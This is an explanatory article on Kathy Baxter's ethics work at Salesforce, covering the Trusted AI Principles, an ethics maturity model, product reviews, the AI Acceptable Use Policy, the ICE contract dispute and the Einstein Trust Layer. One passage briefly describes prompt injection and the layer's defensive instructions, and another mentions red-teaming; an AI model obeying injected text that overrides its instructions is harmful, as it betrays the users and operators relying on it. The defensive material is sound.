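# Kathy Baxter and Salesforce's Trusted AI Principles

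## Kathy Baxter's role at Salesforce and the Trusted AI Principles

Kathy Baxter is a principal architect at the software company Salesforce. In 2018 she wrote the job description for the company's first AI ethics position, then took the job herself. The ethical AI practice, the team that grew around her, reviews Salesforce's AI products for possible harm. The team's early work contributed to the Trusted AI Principles, a set of five commitments. Most of the company's later writing about responsible AI builds on them.

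Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses and public agencies use to keep records of the people they serve and to run sales, marketing and support. These organisations have hundreds of millions of customers of their own, according to ITP Techblog's *Q&A* with Rob Katz, a vice president who works on responsible AI at Salesforce. Many of those customers have never heard of Salesforce. If a bank uses a Salesforce model to help decide who gets a loan, a mistake harms the applicant, who had no say in choosing the software.

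The AI in these products has changed a good deal since Baxter began. Predictive AI learns from past records to make estimates about new cases, such as the chance that a subscriber will cancel. Salesforce has sold predictive features under the Einstein brand since 2016. Generative AI produces new text, images or code. To produce text, it usually uses a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies to prompts. An AI agent uses an LLM to choose and carry out a series of steps. It might look up an order and issue a refund, where an earlier tool would have drafted an email for an employee to send. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents, has been on general sale since 2024.

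### From user research to an ethics post

Baxter holds a bachelor's degree in applied psychology and a master's in engineering psychology from the Georgia Institute of Technology, and she worked in user experience research at Google, eBay and Oracle, according to Salesforce's *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect, Responsible AI & Tech* (2024). User researchers interview and observe the people who use a product to find out what problems they have with its design. Baxter co-wrote a handbook on the method, *Understanding Your Users*, and was doing user research at Salesforce when its chief executive, Marc Benioff, set out his plans for Einstein.

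The industry had a recent example of what could go wrong in Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released to the public in March 2016. Tay learned from its exchanges with people on Twitter. Within a day users had led it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Salesforce, by contrast, was putting Einstein into tools that companies would use on their own customers.

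Salesforce's 2020 account, *How Salesforce Infuses Ethics into its AI*, describes how Baxter began helping the Einstein teams spot ethical risks in their products while she was still a user researcher. She came to think the work needed a dedicated team, and in 2018 she wrote the description for the job she went on to hold. Some profiles give an earlier date, including The Org's *Kathy Baxter*, which has her leading the ethical AI practice from October 2015. That is more likely when she joined the company as a researcher, and Salesforce's own date of 2018 is the better one.

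In 2019 Salesforce hired Paula Goldman as its chief ethical and humane use officer, to lead an Office of Ethical and Humane Use that covers all of the company's technology. Baxter's practice became part of that office. Yoav Schlesinger, a principal in the practice, worked to get product teams to develop what he called "moral muscle memory", so that engineers and designers would raise problems themselves instead of waiting for an ethics team to find them. New employees went through training with the same aim.

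Later company texts make this order of events less clear. When Salesforce introduced its principles for AI agents, it credited the Office with developing the first principles in 2018. But the *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (Salesforce, 2025) dates the Office's founding to six years earlier, or about 2019. According to the 2020 account, the groundwork for the principles was in place by the end of Baxter's first year in the job, before Goldman arrived.

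Baxter's titles have changed with the fashion in names for the field. In 2020 she was architect of the ethical AI practice. By July 2024, when Tech Brew interviewed her for *Salesforce's principal AI ethicist on the state of AI regulation worldwide* (2024), the team was called Responsible AI & Tech. World Economic Forum's *Kathy Baxter* also lists her as a vice president. She appears to still be in the role. The Female Quotient's *Kathy Baxter* listed her as principal architect and vice president in July 2026, and her Salesforce author page still described her as a principal architect in late October, though it used the team's older name. Goldman also remains in office, and in September published *Manage the Machine* (2026), a book on working with AI.

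### What the five principles ask for

Salesforce spent about a year on the text of the principles, collecting comments from staff and managers in every part of the company, including engineering, design, legal, marketing and government affairs. Senior executives then approved it, including Benioff and Keith Block, who were co-CEOs at the time. In *Meet Salesforce's Trusted AI Principles*, Salesforce defends the slow pace by arguing that people are more likely to act on a commitment they helped to write. It makes the same point in its maturity model, which describes the stages through which an ethics practice develops.

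The first principle is that AI should be *responsible*. Salesforce promises to "strive to safeguard human rights", protect the data it holds, follow scientific standards and enforce its policies against abuse. In practice, this includes having teams ask whether they should build a feature before they ask whether they can, and giving customers tools that warn them when a model relies on legally protected characteristics.

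To be *accountable*, the company says it will seek independent feedback and work to reduce harm to customers and consumers. It does this mainly through an Ethical Use Advisory Council, set up in 2018, which brings together outside experts from universities and civil society, executives and frontline employees. The council meets quarterly. Baxter has also sought outside advice on individual projects. For example, she asked external experts to comment on the AI Economist research, which used simulated economies to study tax policy, before Salesforce published it. These outsiders only advise. The council guides the Office, the Office makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

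The *transparent* principle is the most concrete of the five. Customers should be able to understand why a model made a given prediction or recommendation, but the detail they need varies. A data scientist using Einstein Discovery, an analysis tool, will want to see every factor in a model and its strength and direction. A sales representative may find the same display overwhelming. Salesforce also publishes model cards, short documents that describe how a model was built, its intended and unintended uses, its performance and its known risks. By 2020 it had begun publishing them for its "global" models, which pool data from several sources to serve many customers. The cards that Salesforce (2026) now lists cover models the company owns, so a customer using a supplier's LLM would have to consult the supplier's documentation.

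AI should also be *empowering*, supporting human decisions and being usable by people without technical training. Salesforce practices this largely through product design and education. It offers tools that let people build AI applications by clicking instead of coding, and free courses on Trailhead, its training site. This principle conflicts least with Salesforce's commercial interests, since more people will buy software if more people can use it.

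Finally, *inclusive* AI should reflect the values of everyone it affects. Teams run "consequence scanning" workshops, where they list the unintended results a new feature might have and plan how to limit the harm. They also commit to testing models on data that represents the people customers will use them on.

Most of these principles describe what Salesforce strives for, believes or aspires to, so an outsider would find it hard to show that it had broken any of the five. The practices are easier to check, at least in theory, because one can establish whether a model card exists. The "responsible" principle also includes a reference to something enforceable, the agreements that Salesforce expects its customers to comply with, including its acceptable use policy.

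### Two examples: ZIP codes and makeup adverts

The "sensitive fields" feature in Einstein Discovery applies one of the principles in a product. Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Even if the bank leaves race out of the data, other columns may contain much of the same information. ZIP codes often correlate with race in the United States, so a model that uses them can still treat applicants differently by race.

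An administrator marks fields such as age, race or gender as sensitive. The feature then searches the other fields for proxy variables, meaning those that correlate strongly with the sensitive ones, and flags them for review. Salesforce lets the administrator decide whether to drop the sensitive fields and their proxies from the model because the right answer varies. A public university that has to favour in-state students has a good reason to use ZIP codes, but a lender probably does not.

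That flexibility is also the weak point, because a bank can read the warning and still keep the ZIP code. If the check compares fields with one another, as Salesforce describes, it also needs a sensitive field to compare against. A lender that does not record race would have no race field to mark, so the ZIP code might pass without a flag.

In the second example, the ethics team worked with the group behind Marketing Cloud Einstein, which helps companies choose whom to send their marketing to. Together they moved the product from targeting by demographics to targeting by interests and behaviour. Salesforce gives the example of makeup, which more women than men may buy. A company that advertises it only to women misses the men who buy it, as well as transgender and non-binary customers. Whether someone has browsed cosmetics is a better guide to whether they will buy makeup than their gender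 is. The fairer method was therefore also better for sales, which presumably made the change easier to agree on.

However, interests can also be proxies. What people read and buy may reveal their sex about as reliably as a ZIP code reveals race. This does little harm in makeup adverts, but in adverts for jobs or credit, behavioural targeting could bring back the exclusion it was meant to remove. Both examples come from the company's own account, which gives no figures on how many administrators act on the warnings or how the advertising change affected who saw which adverts.

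### The dispute over immigration enforcement

Both cases concern how Salesforce builds its products. The company's dealings with US immigration agencies have repeatedly raised the question of whether the principles affect whom it sells to, which is a harder test.

In March 2018 Salesforce took on US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) as a customer. That June, while the government was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, more than 650 employees signed a letter asking Benioff to reconsider the contract. The work covered software for human resources, managing border activities and communicating with the public, as Meyer reported in *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). Benioff refused. He called the separations immoral but said that the company's software played no part in them, according to Fortune's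 *Marc Benioff Is 'Proud' of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). Salesforce pledged $1 million to organisations helping the families. ITPro's *Salesforce in fresh row over US immigration policy* (2018) reported that a separate $250,000 donation from the company was rejected. It also quoted a post in which Benioff said that CBP "follows our TOS" (terms of service) and that Salesforce had no agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations.

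The Trusted AI Principles could hardly have decided that case, because Salesforce was still drafting them and the reports describe recruitment and communications software, not AI. But Benioff set a pattern when he defended the contract by considering only how the agency used the product, not what else the agency did.

The later episode did involve AI. In October 2025 *The New York Times* obtained internal documents about a Salesforce offer to ICE. According to the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch*, the documents showed the company proposing to use its AI to help the agency hire 10,000 new agents quickly and improve its deportation operations. KTVU's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE* carried the same story, also based on the *Times* screenshots, so it adds little independent confirmation. The American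 Bazaar noted that Salesforce had worked with ICE under the Obama and Biden administrations, and described the offer to help expand enforcement as a marked shift.

The issue resurfaced in February 2026. 404 Media's *Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees* reported, from staff accounts and internal messages, that at a company event in Las Vegas, Benioff joked to employees who had travelled from abroad that ICE agents were in the building to keep an eye on them. More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter saying they were "deeply troubled" by the reported offers to speed up hiring and to vet reports from the agency's tip line, according to HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff's insensitive ICE comment* (2026), which drew on reporting by CNBC. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) described the letter's demand as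 cancelling all *potential* business with ICE. The word "potential" is important because these reports establish that Salesforce offered its AI to ICE, but not that ICE bought it or that any agent used it.

Even so, Salesforce had committed itself to safeguarding human rights and still prepared a proposal to help scale up deportations, which more than a thousand of its employees thought it should not have done. One can argue that deportation under law is compatible with human rights and that an elected government is a legitimate customer, but Salesforce's principles do not settle that argument. The company has declined whole lines of business before. It says it assessed facial recognition in 2017 and chose not to develop it because of concerns about accuracy, bias and privacy. But that decision was about a technology, came before the principles existed, and did not turn away any particular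 customer.

### The AI Acceptable Use Policy

On 23 August 2023 Salesforce published an AI Acceptable Use Policy, which contractually bars customers from using its AI for certain purposes. Crouse reported in *Salesforce Releases AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) that Goldman supervised the writing. The first version ruled out weapons development, adult content, profiling by protected characteristics such as race, biometric identification, medical and legal advice, and decisions with legal consequences. Ethics was one motive for the policy. Another, Salesforce (2023) explained in its announcement, was to align the company with the expectations of partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it offers to customers and who have their own usage rules.

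Salesforce revised the policy for AI agents in 2024. In the version dated 5 August 2025, Salesforce (2025) treats any violation as a material breach of the customer's main agreement, which would ordinarily give it grounds to end the contract. Several of the rules are quite specific:

- A customer may use the AI in an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if a human being makes the final decision and weighs other factors too. The people affected must also have a right to an explanation of the AI's role.
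- Automated decisions on payday loans are off limits even with a human in charge.
- Customers may not use the AI to predict protected characteristics or to categorise people by them. The list includes ethnic origin, political opinions, age, gender, health and likelihood of committing crimes.
- They may not score people on social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.
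- They must tell people when they are dealing directly with an automated system, unless there is a human in the loop.

Further bans on weapons, political campaign material and sexual content apply only to generative AI. In May 2026, Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents* singled out the rule that the company's AI may not give end users individual medical, legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional has reviewed and approved it.

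These rules go further than the product features described above. The bank that keeps ZIP codes in its loan model must now at least leave the final decision to a person and be ready to explain it. On a plain reading, a marketer who used the AI to sort customers by gender would breach the policy. The policy makes an exception for tools that find and reduce bias in Salesforce's own AI, which a feature like sensitive fields needs to work.

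The same policy does not rule out immigration enforcement as a use or ICE as a customer, but it would restrict parts of the ICE proposal. Software that screened job applicants for the agency would probably count as making significant decisions, so a human would have to make the final choice. For the tip line, ICE could not use the AI to predict who was likely to commit a crime or to sort people by ethnic origin. It could probably use the AI to summarize each tip and list the most urgent first for an officer to read. The policy therefore limits how an agency may use the AI but leaves Salesforce free to sell it, the position Benioff took in 2018.

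Enforcement is harder to judge. The policy contains no procedure for auditing customers, and Salesforce can change the terms by posting a new version. The Office has a policy team, separate from Baxter's group, that manages cases and recommends responses to the company's leadership. Neither the policy nor the announcements about it include a figure for how often the Office has acted against a customer, which would be the most useful evidence of whether the rules are enforced.

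### Principles for AI agents

When Agentforce went on general sale, the Office published further principles on accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability. These carry over five guidelines Salesforce wrote for generative AI in 2023, and the company presents them as an addition to the original principles.

They are closer to engineering instructions than the 2018 text is. Under accuracy, for instance, the Office asks for systems that first classify a request and then load only the instructions and tools for that kind of request. An agent that has classified a message as a delivery question should be unable to change a customer's credit limit. Under honesty, agents that send messages on a company's behalf must disclose that AI wrote them. Under empowerment, designers must plan when an agent hands over to a person, and under sustainability, they are asked to use smaller models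 where those will do the job. The original principles contain no commitment on energy use, and they assume that AI makes recommendations to people who then decide. The handovers and the limits on tools matter because that assumption doesn't hold for an agent that acts by itself.

Salesforce has reworded the principles on its current website. People should remain responsible for final decisions on "higher-impact actions", but customers can adjust the oversight settings to suit their tolerance for risk, so the degree of human control depends largely on the customer. Salesforce now also cautions against "excessive signals that could reduce clarity" in disclosure.

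The first version of the safety principle also opened with a duty to mitigate bias and called for bias assessments. The current version covers toxic responses and unsafe actions, and no longer contains the word "bias". The agent principles put more emphasis on accessibility for people with disabilities, but they have no equivalent of the older promise to advance diversity and promote equality. That promise remains in the 2018 principles, which Salesforce has not withdrawn. Bias was the problem behind both the ZIP code warning and the change to ad targeting, but a product team working only from the newer list would find no instruction to look for it.

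## The AI Ethics Maturity Model and how far Salesforce meets it

A company that has adopted principles still has to decide who checks its products for bias, when they check, and what happens if they find any. Baxter's *AI Ethics Maturity Model* (2021) describes how companies come to settle these questions in four stages, from one employee raising doubts to a formal process that can stop a product launch. The format comes from software engineering, where companies have long used maturity models to judge how well developed their working methods are.

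### The four stages

At the *ad hoc* stage, nobody has ethics in their job title. An engineer or researcher notices skewed data, or reads about a failure like Tay, and starts asking whether the company should build something as well as whether it can. Baxter suggests spreading the idea through, for example, informal talks and a discussion group on the company's internal chat. Reviews happen only in teams that welcome them, and each success helps persuade managers. Creating and filling a formal post can take a year or more. Baxter's own path into her job followed this pattern.

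Once executives back the work, the practice becomes *organized and repeatable*. The company forms a team, trains its staff and agrees on principles. Baxter thinks that simply posting a generic list on a website is little more than "ethics washing". At this stage the company usually adds an ethics review to its existing product reviews, often just before launch because that causes the least friction. By then it may be too late to fix problems such as training data that leaves out some of the people the model will affect. Baxter expects it may take "a few painful cases of blocking a launch" before a company moves its reviews earlier.

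A *managed and sustainable* practice has checkpoints throughout development. Managers require workshops on unintended consequences and documents such as model cards, and engineers use software tools to measure bias. The company also tracks what its products do after release, because laboratory tests only approximate their effects. Baxter's example is that even if a facial recognition system makes errors equally often for every group, being misidentified may have worse consequences for an innocent Black man than for an innocent white woman. People need a way to report harm and seek a remedy. A company that sells abroad also needs staff there, since the biases in training data differ by region and language.

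In the last stage, *optimized and innovative*, ethics staff work with privacy, legal, design and accessibility teams from the start. A large company may have a central team that sets standards, as well as ethicists inside product teams. The company sets aside resources in its product plans to fix known ethics problems, and it can use the metrics from the previous stage to set minimum scores for launch.

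The stages overlap more than you would expect from their names. A company sets launch thresholds only in the fourth stage, but the painful blocked launches happen in the second. Someone must therefore have the authority to stop a product long before the company has the metrics to block launches by rule.

### Independence, ethical debt and launch thresholds

Baxter's firmest demand is that a company not judge its ethics staff on product launches or revenue, or penalise them for trying to stop a launch on ethical grounds. A reviewer whose bonus depended on shipping products would lose money by finding a serious problem. The rule removes this incentive to overlook problems, but reviewers are still not fully independent because they rely on the company's executives for their budget and jobs.

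She also asks companies to keep a record of *ethical debt*, the ethics problems they have found in products already on the market. The term is modeled on "technical debt", the extra work engineers create when they choose a quick solution over a good one. A team takes on ethical debt when, for instance, it skips a bias assessment or finds bias and releases the product anyway. Baxter argues that ethical debt can cost far more than technical debt, because the team may have to find new training data, retrain the model or withdraw a feature.

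Suppose a software company is developing a lead-scoring model, which ranks potential buyers so that sales representatives know whom to call first. It trains the model on the records of a client that sells accounting software to small businesses. For years the client's representatives rarely called businesses in immigrant neighbourhoods. Few of those businesses bought anything, so the model learns to give them low scores.

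Before launch, an ethics reviewer asks for a test in which representatives call a random sample of businesses, regardless of their scores. They find 800 willing buyers in other neighbourhoods and 200 in immigrant ones. The model had given high scores to 480 of the 800 (60%) but to only 40 of the 200 (20%). The calls also produce fairer data, so the company retrains the model on it and launches six weeks late.

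Now suppose that nobody runs the test and the company sells the model to 50 clients with similar customers and histories. Representatives stop calling businesses with low scores. With a 60% rate in immigrant neighbourhoods, each client would have reached 120 willing buyers there instead of 40, so each misses 80, or 4,000 in total. The new sales records are also worse than the old ones, because a business that nobody calls is unlikely to buy, and retraining on them would deepen the bias. The company now has to collect fresh data for all 50 clients, retrain their models and explain the problem to them, and these repairs come too late for businesses that needed the software last year.

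A launch threshold is meant to catch such a model before launch. If the company allowed a gap of at most ten percentage points between the two rates, this model would fail with a gap of 40. But Baxter warns that people can manipulate metrics, and that no single metric, or even a few, should decide a launch alone. In the example, a team in a hurry could narrow the gap by making the model worse for everyone else. If the model gave high scores to only 200 of the 800 buyers in other neighbourhoods (25%), the gap would shrink to five points and the model would pass, although no more businesses in immigrant neighbourhoods would get a call. Baxter wants the people who approve launches to understand the metrics well enough to notice this.

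### What the model rests on

Baxter and Schlesinger developed the model by reflecting on their own work and talking to peers at other large US technology companies. Baxter does not report how many people they spoke to or how they compared the answers. She offers no scoring method, so two assessors could easily place the same company at different stages. She also offers no test of whether companies at higher stages do less harm. She cites statistics, including a finding that 90% of consumers think companies have a responsibility to improve the world, but these support having an ethics practice rather than the model's four stages.

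The model also draws on peers from companies that had built ethics teams, so it offers little evidence about companies that tried and gave up. Salesforce announced the model as "a descriptive analysis" of how practices develop, while Baxter presents it as a roadmap for others. The evidence supports the description better than the roadmap. Several companies may well have gone through these stages in this order, but that doesn't make it the best order. Baxter argues that late reviews waste money, which implies that a company starting today should review early from the beginning.

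Other maturity models do include a way to score an organisation. Ravit Dotan and colleagues published one in 2024, based on the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its questionnaire and scoring guidelines give assessors a common basis for comparing companies. But a score measures a company's procedures, which can be thorough without making its products less harmful.

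### How Salesforce reviews its products

Salesforce reached the second stage years ago, and by its own account it now does most of what Baxter asks for in the third. Its main procedure is the Trusted AI Review, which Salesforce described in its 2025 impact report. A product team answers questions about what it plans to build, and the answers produce a risk score. For the riskier products, a product manager from Responsible AI & Tech opens a shared Slack channel with the team and lists the ways the product could cause harm. The manager rates each risk twice, with and without the proposed safeguards, and can ask a separate testing team to check that the safeguards work.

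The timing also fits the third stage. Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI* says that before a team builds much further, reviewers confirm the product's guardrails and the points where a human steps in. The company also says it tracks the safeguards after release.

Salesforce reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing capabilities before deployment in the year to 31 January 2026, according to its *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*. It gave the same figures in May when it introduced its second Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report. The highlights of the stakeholder report generously describe these as "over 600 trusted AI reviews on Salesforce AI products and features", though most of the reviews covered AI that the company uses itself. The accounting firm EY checked some of the environmental and employee data in the stakeholder report but not these counts, so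 Salesforce is the only source for them.

The total averages about twelve reviews a week. Salesforce uses automated triage to pick out the higher-risk cases, and only those get a deeper review by a specialist, with testing "where appropriate". The company doesn't say how many cases got the deeper review. Before deployment, product teams are also "expected to" sign a statement that they have met the company's standards, which is weaker than requiring them to.

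Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives more detail on testing. It is a voluntary filing with the OECD in which companies answer standard questions about how they manage AI risks. By September 2024 Salesforce had tested its generative AI in 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The company reports that testing before launch cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in one marketing feature, and that the share of biased outputs fell from 69% to 4% in work with a partner company. These are the most specific results in its account, but it doesn't give the number of prompts or the standard for calling an output biased. Like Baxter, Salesforce warns about metrics. It says that a toxicity score can't show how severe the toxic output is, and that a model may do well on a public test because the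 questions were in its training data.

Monitoring after release looks like the weakest part of the third stage. In the same filing, Salesforce says that it does all its testing before launch, although it also pays people to find flaws in released products. Customers have feedback buttons and a log of what the AI wrote, and members of the public can report problems to a security email address. But a person treated unfairly by a bank's model may not know that the model came from Salesforce, and would have no access to the log. Baxter asked companies to find out what their AI does to customers and society, which would require actively studying the people it affects.

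### What reviews have changed

The best evidence that the reviews matter comes from individual products. Salesforce's *Responsible AI in practice* describes an agent that estimates which of a student's courses will count at a new university. Reviewers saw that it might be less accurate for smaller colleges, because the training data could contain less about them. They also saw that it could miss matches when course names differed slightly, and that students might mistake an estimate for a final decision. The team replaced loose text matching with structured data and added messages telling students to seek a formal review.

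A second agent, which takes complaints for public agencies, changed more. The team restricted the sensitive types of complaint it handles and gave people a way to reach a human at any point. It also removed the ready-made settings, so an agency has to configure the agent for its own purposes before using it. That makes the product slower to set up, which is a drawback for a company that sells convenience. Salesforce says the changes improved accuracy and made handling safer, but it gives no figures.

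Reviews left something unresolved in two earlier cases. The first involved an agent that emails potential customers. Salesforce found that sales managers would struggle to oversee it, because the system stored each email in a separate customer record and gave them no overall view. By default, the agent delays emails so that managers can check them first, and the ethics team was working to get better oversight tools into the product plan. Baxter would call this ethical debt, and the company was handling it roughly as she recommends. The second case involved a tool that summarises students' records for university advisers. Reviewers worried that it might repeat stereotypes from advisers' notes. Salesforce says it tested the tool for bias and approved it with safeguards, but does not say what the test found. Further testing by the ethics team "was suggested", and Salesforce does not say whether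 it took place.

### Can a review stop a launch?

Salesforce has built part of the fourth stage into its engineering system. Reviewers file ethics problems as bugs, just as engineers do with security flaws. Each bug has an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and Salesforce says that an unresolved one "has the potential to block or delay a launch". In its OECD filing, Salesforce says that higher-risk generative features need approval from several teams, including ethics. It also uses "defined thresholds", along with human judgement, to decide whether safeguards are good enough. The ethics team therefore appears to have a formal means of stopping some products.

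However, Salesforce does not publish those thresholds with its descriptions of the process. Neither those descriptions nor the trusted AI chapter of the stakeholder report says how many launches a review has delayed or stopped. A low number would be hard to interpret, since early reviews should fix most problems before a launch has to be blocked. But a count of serious ethics bugs, and of how many were still open at launch, would show whether the process is enforced. Without that count, the public record supports placing Salesforce in the third stage, with some features of the fourth.

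Baxter's demand for independent staff is the hardest to assess because Salesforce does not explain in these accounts how it evaluates its own reviewers. It does say that goals pass down from the chief executive to every employee in a single business plan. It also has an AI Trust Council of senior executives, which it formed to "align and speed up decision-making for AI products". Neither rules out independent reviews, and a council that includes the ethics office could give reviewers more influence, though its stated purpose does not include protecting reviewers who want to slow decisions down.

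### What the ISO certificate adds

Outside auditors have examined part of this system. ISO 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* (2025) says the company's certification runs from 30 September 2025 to 29 September 2028, with an audit every year and a renewal after three. The certification covers Agentforce, the Einstein AI platform and Slack AI.

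Salesforce told customers that independent auditors had confirmed that its AI "is built and run with transparency and responsibility". That claim is broader than the standard supports. An auditor can check that a company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and tries to improve, but the certificate does not establish that a given agent is accurate or unbiased. ServiceNow, a competitor with the same certification, is more careful and notes that the certification's scope "is limited to" the management system that supports its AI.

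The certificate is still better evidence than the company's own review counts, because outsiders have checked the procedures and will return each year. It also has a different standing in Salesforce's contracts. In a May 2026 list of resources, Salesforce includes the certificate and its model cards in the "Documentation" that a customer's main agreement refers to. Salesforce lists the impact reports, which contain most of the public information about the reviews, only as "Informational Resources".

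## The 2023 generative AI guidelines and the Einstein Trust Layer

A review before launch can catch a badly designed feature, but nobody can review the replies a language model will write to customers after launch. Baxter's team faced this problem in early 2023, when companies were rushing to add the technology behind ChatGPT to their products. On 7 February, she and Goldman published five guidelines for developing generative AI. Later that year, Salesforce introduced the Einstein Trust Layer, a set of controls between its customers' data and LLMs that handles each prompt and reply.

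### The five guidelines

Salesforce's *Generative AI* begins with *accuracy*. Developers should tell users when an answer may be wrong and help them check it, for instance by citing sources. *Safety* covers bias, toxic output and personal data. One measure is to send AI-written code to a sandbox, a separate test environment, to keep it from going straight into a live product. Under *honesty*, Salesforce promises to get consent for the data it trains on and to disclose when AI wrote content that was sent without human involvement, such as a chatbot's reply to a consumer.

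*Empowerment* means deciding which work to automate and which to leave to people, and making the results usable by everyone, for example by generating text descriptions of images that screen readers can read aloud to blind people. *Sustainability* means using models no larger than the job requires, because a small, well-trained model sometimes does better than a large one.

The guidelines build on the Trusted AI Principles, mainly by adding accuracy. A company can compare a predictive model's estimates of subscribers' chances of cancelling with what those subscribers later do. But a generative model can write a fluent description of a refund policy that doesn't exist, and nobody may notice until a customer relies on it. Disclosure also matters more when software can write messages that seem to come from an employee.

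The guidelines set no numerical limits. Baxter told TechRepublic that AI is too varied to treat like a food additive, which a regulator can declare safe below a certain concentration. In early 2024, on Fiddler AI's *Managing the Risks of Generative AI with Kathy Baxter*, she argued that companies should follow a sound process and be open about it. She said harmless results from a bad process are "nothing but sheer luck". Her reasoning is a good argument against one limit for all AI, but a company can still set limits for a particular product, as her maturity model recommends.

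### One email through the Trust Layer

Suppose Jim writes to his internet provider: "My router has been dead since Tuesday. Please ring me on 555-0142. Jim." A support employee opens the email in Salesforce and asks for a draft reply.

The software starts from a template, a prepared prompt with gaps for the customer's details. It fills the gaps from Jim's record, but retrieves only what the employee has permission to see, according to Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey*. If she can't open billing records, the software can't add his payment history to her prompt. Filling the gaps is the first part of *grounding*. The software also searches the provider's help articles by meaning and adds the passage on restarting Jim's model of router, which makes an invented answer less likely.

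The next step is *data masking*. The software looks for text that resembles personal data, such as a number with as many digits as a social security number, and for fields that the company has classified as sensitive. In Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, the name Jim becomes "Person_0" and his phone number gets its own placeholder. The Trust Layer temporarily stores a list that matches each placeholder to the original text.

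*Prompt defense* then adds standing instructions, such as telling the model not to answer when it has no data. Some of these are meant to resist prompt injection, in which someone inserts text to make the model ignore its instructions. The Trust Layer then encrypts the finished prompt and sends it to the LLM, which may belong to an outside provider such as OpenAI. Salesforce's agreement with the provider requires *zero data retention*, so the provider must not keep the prompt or the reply.

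The Trust Layer scores the returned draft, which begins "Hello Person_0", for toxic language. According to Salesforce's *Inside the Einstein Trust Layer* (2023), the detector in October 2023 worked only in English and combined a profanity filter with an AI model that Salesforce had trained on 2.3 million prompts. In that account, 1 was the safest score, but in Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey*, 1 is the most toxic, so anyone who sets up an alert should check which scale applies. In both accounts, the Trust Layer passes the score to the application along with the reply, so the score alone does not block a toxic draft, and what happens to the draft depends on the application.

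Finally, the software puts Jim's name and number back, and the employee accepts, edits or rejects the draft. An audit log records the prompt, the original reply, the scores and what she did with the draft.

### What software enforces and what a contract promises

Salesforce's software does the permission checks, masking, scoring and logging, and customers can test much of this themselves. For example, an administrator could send a prompt containing an invented phone number and check the audit log to see whether the software masked it.

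Salesforce tells users in its training course that the model "forgets the prompt", but zero data retention depends on the model provider keeping its agreement with Salesforce, and a customer would have no easy way to notice a breach. For prompt defense, the software can add the instruction every time, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow it.

Masking makes the contract less critical. If a provider kept Jim's prompt by mistake, the stored complaint about a router would be from "Person_0", not Jim. But Salesforce warns in *Data Masking with Models API* that no detection model is 100% accurate and that data from several countries can make patterns harder to recognise. Masking also limits prompts to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), even for models that can take more. And a message may identify its writer without naming anyone, for example if it comes from the only dentist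 in a village.

The software can also mask too much. Salesforce gives the example of a user who asks for help downloading an Amazon app. The software hides "Amazon" because it is a company name, so the LLM can't tell which app the user means. It can also hide a ten-digit order number that looks like a US phone number. In *Salesforce*, an article for the German technology site heise, Härtfelder doubted whether the checks would work reliably in practice, since masking depends on recognising every sensitive detail.

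### Which guidelines the layer serves

The Trust Layer helps most with accuracy and safety. Grounding gives the model current facts to work from, but none of the steps in Salesforce's 2023 technical account compares the finished reply with those facts, so the employee has to notice if the draft has the wrong button for Jim to press. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* recommends that a person check each reply in most cases and tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for what they send.

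Safety also includes bias, which a toxicity score does not measure. A polite reply would score as non-toxic even if it offered Jim a later repair date than a customer in a richer district would get. Toxicity is also hard to define, Baxter explained on Fiddler AI's programme, because it varies by language, region and dialect. She said a Spanish-language detector needs examples from Spain, Argentina and Mexico, as well as from Spanish speakers in the United States.

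The layer does less for the other three guidelines. The provider can see from the audit log that AI drafted the reply, but Jim can't. Salesforce's developer documentation replaces "honesty" with "transparency", and its short description of that principle omits the duty to disclose AI authorship, although the Acceptable Use Policy has its own disclosure rule. The employee can reject a draft, which supports empowerment. The layer doesn't measure energy use, though Salesforce uses smaller models for narrow tasks such as summarising service cases.

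Baxter's documented contribution is to the guidelines. She has explained the Trust Layer in public, but Salesforce's accounts of how it works do not credit her with its design. *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, a Salesforce training unit that uses the system's newer name, links the layer to her earlier work by citing the five original principles as part of the reason for building it.

### Why masking is off for agents

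If an Agentforce agent answers Jim without an employee's involvement, his name and phone number go to the LLM exactly as he wrote them, because Salesforce switched masking off for agents, probably in 2024. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains that masking slowed agents down and interfered with the way they plan and carry out tasks, and that many customers reported less accurate answers. For example, an agent looking for accounts similar to a given one has nothing to compare them with if placeholders hide that account's details.

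The reasoning is plausible, because an employee can ignore a useless draft and write her own, while an agent may act on its mistake. But the exception applies however sensitive the data is. Atlan's *Agentforce Data Governance*, citing Salesforce's 2026 help pages, adds that masking is off even for a prepared prompt template if an agent calls it. Masking still works when an employee runs the same template in Salesforce's Prompt Builder. Atlan sells data governance software and has an interest in pointing out gaps, but it agrees with Salesforce on this point.

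The exception still appears to hold in late 2026. In late November, Salesforce's training course still described masking as "currently disabled for agents", and none of the 15 changes in Salesforce's *Top Innovations in the Winter ’27 Release*, which came out on 12 October, restores it. However, Härtfelder described masking as active for agents, and Salesforce's *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer* lists masked data among the contents of an agent's audit log. The Salesforce pages that directly address the exception all say masking is off.

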